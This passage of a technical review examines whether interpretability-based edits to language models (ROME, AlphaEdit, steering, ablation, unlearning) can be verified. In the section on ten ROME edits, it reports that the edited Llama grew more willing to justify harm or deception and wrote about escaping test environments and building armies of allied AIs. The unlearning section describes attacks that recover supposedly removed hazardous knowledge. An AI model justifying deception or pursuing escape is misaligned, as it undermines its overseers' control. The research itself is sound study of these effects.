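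Tracing still helped ROME's developers identify the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it edits the model's processing of that token rather than another. But tracing doesn't justify the choice of layer. The experiments covered only short factual sentences and two models that are small and old by present standards, so tracing might be a better guide for other behaviours. Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably help to improve editing methods at some point.

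### Edits that work in other places

ROME's success at nearly every layer also weakens the inference from a successful edit back to a location. In an earlier calculation, one successful prediction raised confidence in an explanation from 50% to 91%, because the rival explanation would have produced the same result only 10% of the time. Suppose instead that an edit in the wrong layer would succeed 96% of the time. Success then raises confidence in the chosen layer to only

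$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.96} \approx 51\%$$

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a case in which the evidence for a location looked much stronger than this. An existing method makes the answers of Alpaca-7B, a small model with 1,024 attention heads, more truthful. It trains a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and adds a vector to the output of each. As a control, the researchers made the same kind of edit to 16 randomly chosen heads, and repeated this 16 times. Editing the located heads worked far better, and editing the random ones often had no noticeable effect.

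Most people would take this as good evidence that the 16 heads are special. But the choice of heads and the choice of vectors both came from the same activations. If a head's classifier is poor, the vector estimated for that head will also be poor, and steering may fail for that reason alone. A fairer comparison uses the best edit available at each location, so the researchers trained the edits on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. In each layer, the trained edit adds this to the residual stream:

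$$\langle a, o \rangle \sum_{h \in H} W_h\, b_h$$

Here $H$ is the set of chosen heads in the layer, $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes, and $o$ is the combined output of all the layer's heads. Training sets the vectors $b_h$, which determine what the edit adds, and $a$, which determines how strongly the edit acts on a given input.

With trained edits, editing the 16 located heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices in every layer, which the researchers treated as the best achievable result. But editing the random heads that had failed earlier often worked just as well. The researchers then tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched the fine-tuning result, though none of those five had an accurate classifier.

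These edits were less local than they sound, because the vector $a$ takes input from every head in the layer. An edit to a single head changes only that head's output, but the change can depend on information from all 32 heads. This makes it less surprising that some arbitrary heads were enough. It doesn't support the original finding, though, because edits to the located heads could use the same information and still did no better. The located heads did keep a slight lead on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers. They may therefore have some connection with what the model knows, but no special role in what it writes.

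The study distinguishes several meanings of "located". In the weakest sense, a behaviour is located in a component if some edit there can change it, so every successful edit meets this standard. In the strongest sense, the component is the only one that can produce the behaviour, or is at least necessary for it. Monitoring truthfulness by watching a few attention heads requires the strong sense. There may be useful meanings in between, but the researchers could find none that would apply to a component when editing it works no better than editing one picked at random.

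Barez's proposal to treat a successful edit as confirmation of the finding behind it has this problem. A developer has to make a serious attempt at an edit somewhere else, as well as show that the same recipe fails on random components. The random-component test isn't enough by itself, since the located heads passed it.

The problem is worst for methods that search for an edit, because the search may produce the wanted behaviour from almost any starting point. ROME is one of these methods, since it uses gradient descent to find a new value. Ablation doesn't involve a search, so if switching a feature off ends a behaviour and switching off similar features doesn't, the feature probably contributed to the behaviour, though others may have too.

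### Training only the located layers

Another way to test whether a location is useful is to train a model twice on the same data, once allowing changes only in the located layers and once allowing them everywhere. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) did this with small AI agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, an agent told to ship the draft addressed to Sam might ask which draft the user means, even though there is only one. A fixed rule stood in for a human supervisor, flagging these questions and supplying the right action. The study required models that asked unnecessarily only some of the time, and only 5 of 13 candidate families qualified.

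In all five families, the team found a direction at a particular layer that influenced whether the agent asked or acted. When they pushed activations along it, well past the average for cases where the agent acted, 72–100% of unnecessary questions turned into actions. Random directions almost never had this effect, but they were given a milder push, which makes the comparison somewhat uneven. With the milder push, the located direction worked on 75% of cases in one family but only 12–20% in the other four.

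The team then trained two LoRA adapters for each model, with the same corrections and settings. To pass, an adapter had to halve both the supervisor's interventions and a broader measure of the burden of supervision. It also had to lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and leave the model's general abilities nearly intact.

| Model | Adapter on the located layers | Adapter on all layers |
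|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed in all 3 runs | Failed in all 3, losing 11 to 14 legitimate questions |
| Gemma 2 2B | Failed in its only run, after which the agent never asked | Passed in its only run |
| OLMo-3-7B | Failed in all 3, losing 12 to 15 legitimate questions | Passed in all 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Failed in all 3, losing 51 to 92 legitimate questions | Passed in 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed in 1 of 3, with supervision costs down 28%, 49.5% and 72% | Passed in all 3 |

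The Qwen result is what supporters of interpretability-based edits would hope for. After training on all 36 layers, the agent asked fewer legitimate questions and started repeating a question the user had already answered. The adapter limited to the 8 located layers avoided both problems. However, the two methods differed in how many weights they could change as well as in where those weights were. Training an adapter on eight other layers would help to show whether the location was responsible.

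The failure on Gemma shows that a change to fewer layers can have a broader effect on behaviour, so a checker can't assume that an edit to a few layers has a narrow effect. The team varied the number of layers the adapter could change. With three layers, the agent didn't learn the corrections at all. With 8 to 12, it learned never to ask. It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about unclear ones only when the adapter could change 18 of the 26 layers.

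Zavattari and colleagues also tried to predict which models would suit located training, recording their predictions in their notes before evaluating each edited model. Their first rule compared the direction for asking with a direction for the style of the reply. If the two were nearly perpendicular, as in Qwen, the located adapter should win. But they were even closer to perpendicular in OLMo-3, where the located adapter lost. The second rule was that located training would fail if the located layer was near the middle of the model, because the layers above could undo the change. For Phi-4, the first rule predicted that the located adapter would pass, while the second predicted that it would lose too many legitimate questions. Both were wrong, because in the first run the adapter kept enough legitimate questions but cut supervision costs by only 28%, too little to pass. The team decided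 not to fit a third rule to the same five models.

There was good evidence that each direction influenced the decision, but the developer still could not reliably predict from it whether training the located layers would work better than ordinary fine-tuning. The developer had to train both adapters and test them. For verification, this unpredictability matters more than the number of wins and losses.

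The same directions were a more dependable guide to changes made at run time. The team steered Qwen only when its activations indicated that a request was clear and that the agent was about to ask a question. This cut total failures by 74–83%, whereas instructing the agent not to ask unnecessary questions increased the supervisor's interventions. The located adapter reduced the burden of supervision on Qwen even more than steering did. On Gemma, however, steering along the located direction cut that burden by 63%, whereas the located adapter left an agent that never asked questions. Pushing activations along the direction changed most decisions in all five families, while training the layers around it passed consistently in only one. This may be partly because the team had located the direction by changing activations. Hase and colleagues take a similar view of causal tracing. They think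 it shows where activations carry information about a fact, whereas an editor needs to know which weights to change. A localisation experiment may therefore be a better guide to an edit that closely resembles it than to one that works differently.

Even at run time, changing the agent's behavior with a direction didn't confirm what that direction represented. In Gemma, the team derived the style direction by instructing the agent always to ask or never to ask. With the milder push, this direction made the agent act instead of asking in all 76 test cases, while the direction learned from the agent's actual decisions did so in only 9. A developer who had tried only the style direction could have concluded that the model used it to decide whether to ask.

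Information in a model's activations may also have no influence on the behaviour that seems to depend on it. In four of the five families, classifiers showed that the model asked unnecessary questions even when it had correctly represented the request as clear. The team changed this representation in Qwen and Gemma, which made almost no difference to whether the agent asked. Editing the model's sense of ambiguity would therefore have failed to prevent the questions, even though it would have been a reasonable plan based on a correct reading of the activations.

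### Reading a location from an edit

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) uses an edit to look for where a model stores a fact. It uses MEMIT to make Gemma 2 2B place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then compares maps of the features that contribute to the answer before and after the edit. The maps come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates what a model's MLPs compute. Features that disappear after the edit are candidates for the old fact, and those that appear are candidates for the new one.

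The results for this edit are easy to interpret. The features that disappeared include ones for the Louvre and the French Revolution, and those that appeared include ones for Roman antiquity and the papacy. But the raw comparison flags far too many changes. Across 500 edits, features that appeared made up 94% of the edited model's map, and features that disappeared made up 27% of the original model's map. Friedman and Song then discarded changes no larger than those on prompts about other facts, which reduced the shares to 14% and 3%.

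They tested the flagged features on 24 edits by activating or suppressing groups of them in the unedited model. For comparison, they tested equally large groups chosen by ranking all features by their influence on the answer. Activating the flagged features raised the new answer's score by 10.0, compared with 5.9 for the simple ranking. Suppressing them lowered the old answer's score by 42.4, compared with 41.3. Once they discarded the small changes, the simple ranking did better, by 35.3 to 24.8. The old answer is the one the model learned in training, so the method had little or no advantage in locating the original fact.

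Some of the flagged features seem to be traces of the edit. One feature with no readable meaning was among the top features in 12 of 25 edits, most of them unrelated. It became active at the subject's name, in one of the layers that MEMIT changes. Any method that infers a location from an edit can flag such traces by mistake, because the edit has its largest effects where the editor chose to make it. The transcoder also became less accurate on the edited fact, since it had learned to approximate the original model.

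Friedman and Song warn that "a localization can be wrong and still look convincing". A ranked list of readable features can seem to show how a model stores a fact when it only shows changes in an approximation of the model. Friedman and Song advise against using such results to say which facts a deployed model stores unless someone has verified them independently. Anyone checking an edit should be equally cautious about the feature descriptions that come with it.

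### Locations that change with the sample

If a location is a property of the model, researchers should find it again with a new sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested this for circuits, sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour. The study used three simple language tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, and three models with up to about a billion weights.

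They first measured the exact causal effect of single connections in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation from one prompt to another was often about half the mean. To save computation, researchers usually estimate these effects from gradients, and with such estimates the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The team then drew 100 new samples from each set of prompts, searched for a circuit with each one, and measured how far any two circuits $A$ and $B$ overlapped:

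$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average overlap was 0.561. If two circuits of equal size overlap this much, about 72% of the connections in each also appear in the other. The average was higher when the team used freshly generated prompts (0.790) or reworded ones (0.799), so the instability may partly result from how the resampling reuses some prompts and omits others.

The choice of method could matter much more than the sample. In one Llama model, the team changed how they combined scores across prompts and what they replaced activations with, and the overlap between the two circuits fell to 0.086. A developer using one set of choices and a checker using the other would have identified almost entirely different components for the same behaviour.

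Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. They leave open the possibility that a true circuit exists, since larger samples or better estimates might reduce the variation. But a developer who reports a location from one sample and one method hasn't shown that another sample or method would lead to the same place.

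Stability isn't enough either, because a method can reliably find something that has nothing to do with what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper collects studies with similar results in AI, in which classifiers, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In the paper's own demonstration, a classifier trained on the activations of an untrained language model had some success at telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

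A developer can guard against this by repeating the analysis on copies of the model with randomised weights. The chance that the real model outscores all $B$ copies by luck is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 copies are enough to bring it below 5%. The test needs no retraining, and a checker could reasonably ask for it whenever an edit depends on a claimed location.

Random copies can't help when several explanations of the trained model fit equally well. Suppose a model's output is $y = \max(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are two components that both equal 1 on a normal prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. Restoring either component in the corrupted run brings the output back to 1, so causal tracing would give each full credit. Switching off either one in the normal run leaves the output at 1, so ablation would give neither any credit. A researcher who looked only at $a$ could conclude that it produces the behaviour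 or that it plays no part, depending on the method. Switching off both would show that the output depends on the pair, but nobody can try every combination of components in a large model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, not just one.

### A useful place to act

Supporters of interpretability-based edits can reply that a developer only needs a place where an edit works, even if other places would have worked too. Much of the evidence fits this reply. ROME's default layer is a good place to edit even for facts that tracing locates elsewhere. Steering at the located layer changed the agents' decisions in all five families, and on Qwen the located adapter beat the unrestricted one. The reply is also consistent with the DeepMind team's view that interpretability should be judged by how well it works on practical tasks.

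If editing many other components would have worked as well, the location of the edit tells a checker how the developer changed the behaviour, but not what produces it. This removes much of the case for easier verification. The checker can't infer that the behaviour has no other source, or that monitoring the edited component would reveal if the behaviour returned. The edit's success also isn't evidence that the developer understood the component. The checker has to test the model to establish that the edit works, just as with fine-tuning.

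A checker can learn some things about an edit without knowing where the model stored the original fact. A ROME edit satisfies $W'k_* = v_*$ wherever that was, and the key still shows which subject triggers the change. The localisation experiments don't cast doubt on this, because it describes the edit and not how the model worked before. Developers often combine claims about both, as in "this layer stores the fact, and we have replaced it". A checker can confirm much of the claim about replacement from the weights, but the claim about storage needs separate evidence, including attempts to edit the fact elsewhere.

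Ablation depends more on the developer's account of the original model, since it adds nothing new that a checker could inspect. But it has the shortest step from finding a component to editing it, because researchers can locate the component by switching it off and then make the edit by leaving it off. SHIFT, which improved a classifier by removing features it depended on, comes close to this. If a behaviour depends on a component, there is good reason to expect that removing the component will change the behaviour, provided nothing else takes over its role. The dependence doesn't show what else in the model was using the component.

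## Whether the effects of an edit stay contained

An edit may change only one of a model's many matrices and still affect its answers on almost any topic, because every token of every prompt passes through that matrix. For a ROME edit, a checker can calculate how much the edit changes the matrix's output for any given input. It is much harder to work out how that change, or the removal of a component, will affect the rest of the model.

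### How a rank-one edit reaches other inputs

ROME adds a column vector times a row vector to the matrix $W$, so that the key $k_*$ for the edited subject produces the new value $v_*$. Multiplying the added part by another key $k$ gives the effect of the edit on that key's output:

$$W'k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Because the fraction is a single number, the edit moves every output along the same line, and inputs differ only in how far and in which direction their outputs move along it. The fraction is 1 for the edited key. For any other key, it is proportional to $k_*^\top C^{-1}k$, which measures how much the two keys overlap, with less weight on directions that the layer's keys often use.

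Suppose that keys have two coordinates, that $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, and that the edit should change the output for $k_* = (1,0)$ from $(1,0)$ to $v_* = (1,1)$. An input's overlap with $k_*$ is then its first coordinate. The output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ shifts by 0.6 in its second coordinate, an unintended change that is 60% of the full edit. The input $(0,1)$ has no overlap with $k_*$, so its output does not change.

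The matrix $C$ determines which inputs the side effects fall on. If the layer often receives the input $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that $C$ becomes $I + 9uu^\top$, the shift for $u$ falls to 0.09. But the output for $(0,1)$, which the edit previously did not change, now shifts by −0.64. ROME thus shifts side effects from common inputs to rare ones. Because $C$ comes from Wikipedia text, testing the edited model on similar text would tend to make the edit look better contained than it is.

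A checker can use the formula to search for side effects. Running the original model up to the edited layer gives the key for each token of a prompt, and the fraction shows how much of the edit that token receives. From a million stored prompts, the checker could test the thousand with the largest overlap. The same calculation would work for a rank-one adapter on a single matrix, but not for fine-tuning that alters every layer, because each layer's change also alters the inputs to the next. The size of the shift doesn't fully predict whether an answer changes, because a large shift may have little effect on later layers, and a small one can be enough when two answers are almost tied.

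### Protecting a list of inputs

AlphaEdit replaces ROME's compromise between inputs with a strict rule. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of facts they want to preserve as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. They then construct a projection $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$, and allow only changes of the form $\Delta P$. The outputs for the listed keys then stay the same, however large the change is:

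$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta\,(PK_0) = WK_0$$

In the two-coordinate example, protecting $(0.6, 0.8)$ restricts the edit to one direction, $(0.8, -0.6)$. To shift the output for $(1,0)$ by the full amount, the edit's row vector has to be 1.25 times that vector, or $(1, -0.75)$. This shifts the output for $(0,1)$ by −0.75. The table gives the shift in the second coordinate for each input.

| Input | ROME, $C = I$ | ROME, $(0.6, 0.8)$ common | AlphaEdit, $(0.6, 0.8)$ protected |
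|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, the edited key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The last column assumes that the edit takes full effect, but the actual method also penalises large changes. With that penalty, this edit would produce only 39% of the intended change, and the output for $(0,1)$ would shift by −0.29.

Protecting one input uses up half of the available directions in this example, but large models have far more. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 coordinates, so protecting one input leaves 6,399 directions. The length of the edit's row vector then depends on how much of the edited subject's key lies outside the protected directions. If that part is only a tenth as long as the whole key, the vector has to be ten times as long as it would be with no protection and $C = I$. Unlisted inputs that overlap with this longer vector will shift by more.

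Fang and colleagues build their list from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, many more than there are directions, so few directions, if any, are completely free. They count a direction as free if the sampled keys have almost no component along it, with a cut-off of 0.01 on the eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$, so even the listed facts are only approximately protected. An unlisted fact is protected only if its key happens to lie in the protected directions.

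### Edits that accumulate

A side effect that is negligible after one edit can become serious after thousands. Suppose, for illustration, that each edit shifts an unrelated output vector by 1% of its length. If the shifts point in random directions, they partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of edits, so 2,000 edits move the output by about 45% of its length. If the shifts all point the same way, 2,000 edits move it by 20 times its length.

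Models edited many times with ROME or MEMIT gradually decline and eventually collapse, and AlphaEdit was partly a response to this. It protects the listed facts and also penalises changes to the outputs for facts it has already edited. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores after 2,000 edits and extended the test to 10,000. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, as percentages. Fang and colleagues measured the first four rows, and Suresh and Hariharan the last two.

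| Edits | New answer preferred | New answer preferred, reworded prompt | Right answer preferred for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| 2,000 with ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| 2,000 with MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| 2,000 with AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| 5,000 with AlphaEdit | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| 10,000 with AlphaEdit | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |

After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit scored far higher than the older methods, but its score for neighbouring facts had still fallen by more than 21 points. After 5,000 edits, all three scores were close to 50%, about what chance would give, so the model had lost both the new facts and the old ones.

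The other three models in the longer test also fell to about 50% at 5,000 edits. One of them, GPT-J, was back at 97.8% on the edited facts after 10,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether it had really recovered. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits, so someone checking only the edited facts and their neighbours would have missed a loss of safety.

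How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model. It made 2,000 edits to Qwen2.5-3B with 99.8% success, and the model's score on neighbouring facts fell by only 4 points. On Gemma 2 2B, the success rate reached 45% and the score on neighbouring facts fell from 86% to 55%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is an extra normalisation step after each of Gemma's MLPs, which rescales whatever the edited matrix adds. The projection may be mathematically correct and still fail to produce a usable edit in a model with a different design.

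Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text, even though their probability-based scores matched the published ones. Fixing a bug in the text-generation code helped the unedited model but not the edited ones, and they could not tell whether the remaining problem came from the code or from the edits. Fang and colleagues had reported nearly normal fluency for Llama 3 8B after the same number of edits, and the disagreement is unresolved.

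### Implied facts

An edit can also be contained too tightly. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy and include it in a list of Rome's landmarks. A question about whether the tower is in Italy names the tower, so it triggers the edited key and the model has some chance of answering correctly. A request for Rome's landmarks doesn't mention the tower, so the edit affects the answer only as far as the request's keys overlap with the edited one. That overlap has no necessary connection with what follows logically from the new fact.

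Protecting facts from an edit can make this worse, because the protected facts may include some that ought to change. Protection may be partly why AlphaEdit failed to carry the false baking temperature into related tasks, although Slocum and colleagues didn't test this. But most of the edited Qwen3.5's chat answers fitted the new fact, which suggests that a recent model can infer some of a fact's consequences while generating an answer, even if the edit didn't store them.

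The spillover formula can show how much of the edit each prompt receives, but not whether the answer to that prompt should change.

### Components that compensate for each other

Removing a component raises a different problem, because other components may do the same job. If either of two components can supply an answer, the model loses that answer only when both are removed. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads to test, and testing pairs may not be enough, because some jobs may have more than one backup.

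Researchers first saw a model compensate for removed parts in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and when these were removed, other heads took over part of their work. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reports a similar effect in a much larger model, with 7 billion weights. The team replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this at the middle layers, across 1,209 factual prompts, later layers restored about 70% of what the model's preferred answer had lost. Another attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less.

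The recovery occurred even though DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, one suspected cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favors networks with backups. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall and colleagues, 2023) explained part of the recovery in GPT-2 Small by studying heads that lower the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. When the heads that copy "Mary" are removed, these heads have less to suppress. Two of these suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the recovery.

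In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) then looked for the effect in ordinary text by removing single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. They compared how much a head adds directly to the score of the correct next token with how much that score falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. In some cases the model gave the correct token a higher score without the head.

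Some of this recovery, perhaps 30%, came from normalisation. Models divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing an answer. Removing one contribution usually makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number makes the remaining contributions count for more. Another part of the recovery came from small sets of neurons that differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation or follow simple rules. If so, someone checking an ablation would have to find its side effects by testing.

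Two later studies give more reason for hope. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses self-repair to find backup components. It removes the main circuit for a behaviour, then looks for components that seemed weak before but have become important. After an ablation edit, a checker could likewise search the edited model for components that support the behaviour, instead of relying on a map of the original model.

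The other study, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), disputes that self-repair is a reaction to damage. It argues that some components always counteract a stronger one. Suppose that one neuron adds 10 to an answer's score and that another responds to it by subtracting 6 (invented figures). Removing the first neuron takes away 10 but also ends the subtraction of 6, so the score falls by only 4, even though no repair mechanism has switched on.

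To test this, they used pairs of true and false statements and four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each from a different family. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the ability to tell true from false. The team varied the signal in these neurons by degrees, instead of removing it all at once, and measured what other components contributed to the verdict. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite statement, then component $r$ should contribute

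$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution without the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A component acting as an emergency backup would contribute its usual amount until the signal weakened past some point, then contribute more. If the response were fixed, the contribution would instead change linearly with the signal, and it would oppose the main neurons if $\gamma_r$ were negative.

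Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others, with a median error of up to 9% of each component's range. The team could also partly predict the size of the slopes from the weights alone, by measuring how closely what the main neuron writes matches what the other component reads. The rank correlation between this measure and slope size was 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model.

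If this holds for other behaviours, a checker could use the weights to predict which components an ablation will disturb most, before running any tests. The evidence is still narrow, because it comes from one kind of question with a one-word answer, and the team selected components whose outputs relate to words for truth or falsehood. The weights didn't predict whether a component would push with the main neurons or against them. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect here, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so the two studies may be measuring partly different things.

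Further evidence that removals can be predictable comes from a 2024 method called COAR, by Shah, Ilyas and Madry. It removes many random groups of components, records how the model's output changes, and fits a linear model in which each component $i$ has a fixed effect $w_i$. The predicted output after removing a group $S$ is then

$$\hat{f}(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

where $b$ is a constant. This simple sum predicted the effects of many new removals, in image classifiers as well as language models. Interactions between components must therefore be small in many cases, or the sum would fail.

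But a model that fits well on average can still be badly wrong in the case that worries a checker. For example, two components might each be able to do a job alone, so that the output is 1 unless both are missing. If each is missing from 10% of the random groups, independently of the other, the best linear model predicts 0.91 when one is missing and 0.81 when both are. The first prediction is close to the true value of 1, but the second should be 0. Both components are missing in only 1% of the groups, so this error barely affects the average fit. Ahmad and colleagues also found that, in models with two main neurons, slightly weakening both changed the other components by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone.

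A linear model can give a useful first estimate of the total effect when a developer removes 55 features together, as in SHIFT. The developer still has to test the combination, and any later edit to the AI model creates a new combination to test.

### Free-form answers after ten edits

Most of these experiments examine a single word or probability. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared models' free-form answers in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They used ROME to make ten successive edits to Llama 3 8B. One edit changed Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, Albania, and another changed Mohammad Naseem's to Tajikistan. Others changed dates, parents and universities.

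The edits succeeded on the usual measures. Average accuracy on the edited questions rose from 36% to 98%, and by the same amount on reworded versions. Accuracy on questions one step of reasoning away from the edited ones barely changed, from 57% to 59%. It improved for two of the edits, got worse for three and stayed the same for five.

Results on a standard test of personality and values also changed little, by an average of about 1.5 percentage points per category. The test measures how likely the model is to answer "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether it agrees with a statement. It contains 1,000 statements in each of 135 categories, such as agreeableness, narcissism and the wish to acquire power.

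The team then had both versions of Llama respond freely to three sets of prompts: the same personality statements, sentence openings from Wikipedia, and questions that invite common misconceptions. They divided the prompts into 200 groups by topic. For each group, a language model read 20 responses from each version and proposed a description of how the two versions differed. A second language model then used this description to score new responses, one at a time, on how well they fitted one version or the other. It was not told which version had written them. The team accepted a description only if these scores separated the two versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

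They applied the same procedure to two other modified models. One was a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The other was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the written reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. That training should change the model's behaviour a great deal. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Personality statements (135 groups) | Sentence openings (50 groups) | Misconception questions (15 groups) |
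|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ROME edits | 41.0 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |

The ROME edits produced about 91 validated differences out of a possible 200, compared with about 11 for unlearning and 146 for the training on reasoning. On sentence openings, however, the ten small factual edits produced more differences than the training on reasoning. The team checked each description of the unlearned model with 400 responses and each description of the edited model with only 200, so a weaker test doesn't explain why unlearning produced fewer differences.

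The edited model often drifted towards the topics of its edits. It brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in answer to unrelated prompts, and when given the opening of a sentence about an entertainer, it often wrote about a political figure instead. One might expect this from the formula for spillover, because a ROME edit pushes every overlapping input in the same direction. If that direction leads towards "Tirana" for one subject, it may lead towards Albania for others. Pope and colleagues attribute the drift to the edits, but they didn't measure the overlap between keys.

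Other changes had no obvious connection with the edited facts. The edited model tended to treat prompts as items in a psychological assessment, adding rating scales and diagnostic labels, perhaps because the edits were written as structured questions. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. Its probability of agreeing with statements about escaping from a restricted test environment hardly changed, but in response to them it wrote more about imprisonment and about building armies of allied AIs, which nobody would have thought to test for from reading the list of ten edits.

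The exact number of differences found depends on which model judges the responses. With two other judges, the average for the ROME edits fell by roughly half, although all three judges ranked the three changes in the same order. A description can also pass when only part of it is accurate, because it only has to help the judge tell the versions apart. The method samples typical answers, so it would miss a behaviour that only a rare trigger produces.

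The results also don't show that fine-tuning is better contained than editing. The edited and unlearned models had different starting points, and their developers had different goals, since one set out to add ten false facts about assorted people and machines and the other to suppress one fictional world. The unlearned model also had side effects, such as leaving blanks and giving vaguer or less accurate completions. ROME's designers meant it for single edits. Its scores on GPT-J held steady through ten edits, but they measured only facts, not how the model wrote about everything else. Repeating the comparison after each of the ten edits, and again with a method designed for many edits, would show whether the drift begins with the first edit or builds up over several.

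## Whether removed knowledge is gone

In that comparison, the model fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter showed far fewer side effects than the one edited with ROME, but that doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. Removal is the hardest claim about an edit to verify, because a model that has lost a piece of knowledge can give the same test answers as one that has it but doesn't use it. The difference matters to developers who remove knowledge on purpose, which researchers call unlearning, because knowledge still in the weights may return when someone asks differently or trains the model further.

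### What would count as removal

The usual aim of unlearning is a model that behaves as though it had never seen the unwanted material. Let $f_0$ be a model that really never saw it, and $f^*$ the model after unlearning. Let $R$ be any attempt to recover the knowledge, from rewording a question to further training, and let $s(f, R)$ be a model's score on questions about the material after that attempt. The knowledge is gone if

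$$s(f^*, R) \approx s(f_0, R) \quad \text{for every } R \text{ within some budget}$$

The knowledge is merely suppressed if $f^*$ and $f_0$ score the same on ordinary questions but $f^*$ scores much higher after some other attempt to extract it. The definition must limit the attacker's budget because anyone with enough documents could also teach the material to $f_0$. Knowledge therefore counts as removed if, within that budget, an attacker can get no more of it from the unlearned model $f^*$ than from $f_0$.

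Recovering supposedly removed knowledge shows that it was not gone, but a failed attempt may only mean that the attempt was weak. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, ran an automated search for text that would make two unlearned models produce hazardous answers. Both kept producing gibberish. One of them had been trained with RMU, a fine-tuning method that makes a model's activations random on hazardous text while keeping them the same on other text. Other researchers had already defeated such established methods given enough computing power, so the team concluded that its own attack was too weak or of the wrong kind. A checker can take the same precaution by first testing an attack on a model known to still contain knowledge it appears to have lost.

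The definition also requires a comparison with a second model trained without the unwanted material. Almost nobody has one, because training a second large model would cost as much as training the first.

### Retraining on related facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed a test that doesn't need the second model. They split the facts a model was supposed to have forgotten into two groups, fine-tuned the model on one group, and tested it on the other. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, just as one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. If the model then answers questions about the second group correctly, it can't have learned the answers from the fine-tuning, so they must have already been in its weights.

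For knowledge from the original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. That figure somewhat overstates the knowledge recovered, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions includes lucky guesses. For example, if a hypothetical model scored 60% on four-option questions before unlearning, recovering 88% of that would give about 53%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores shows that about 79% of the knowledge would have returned.

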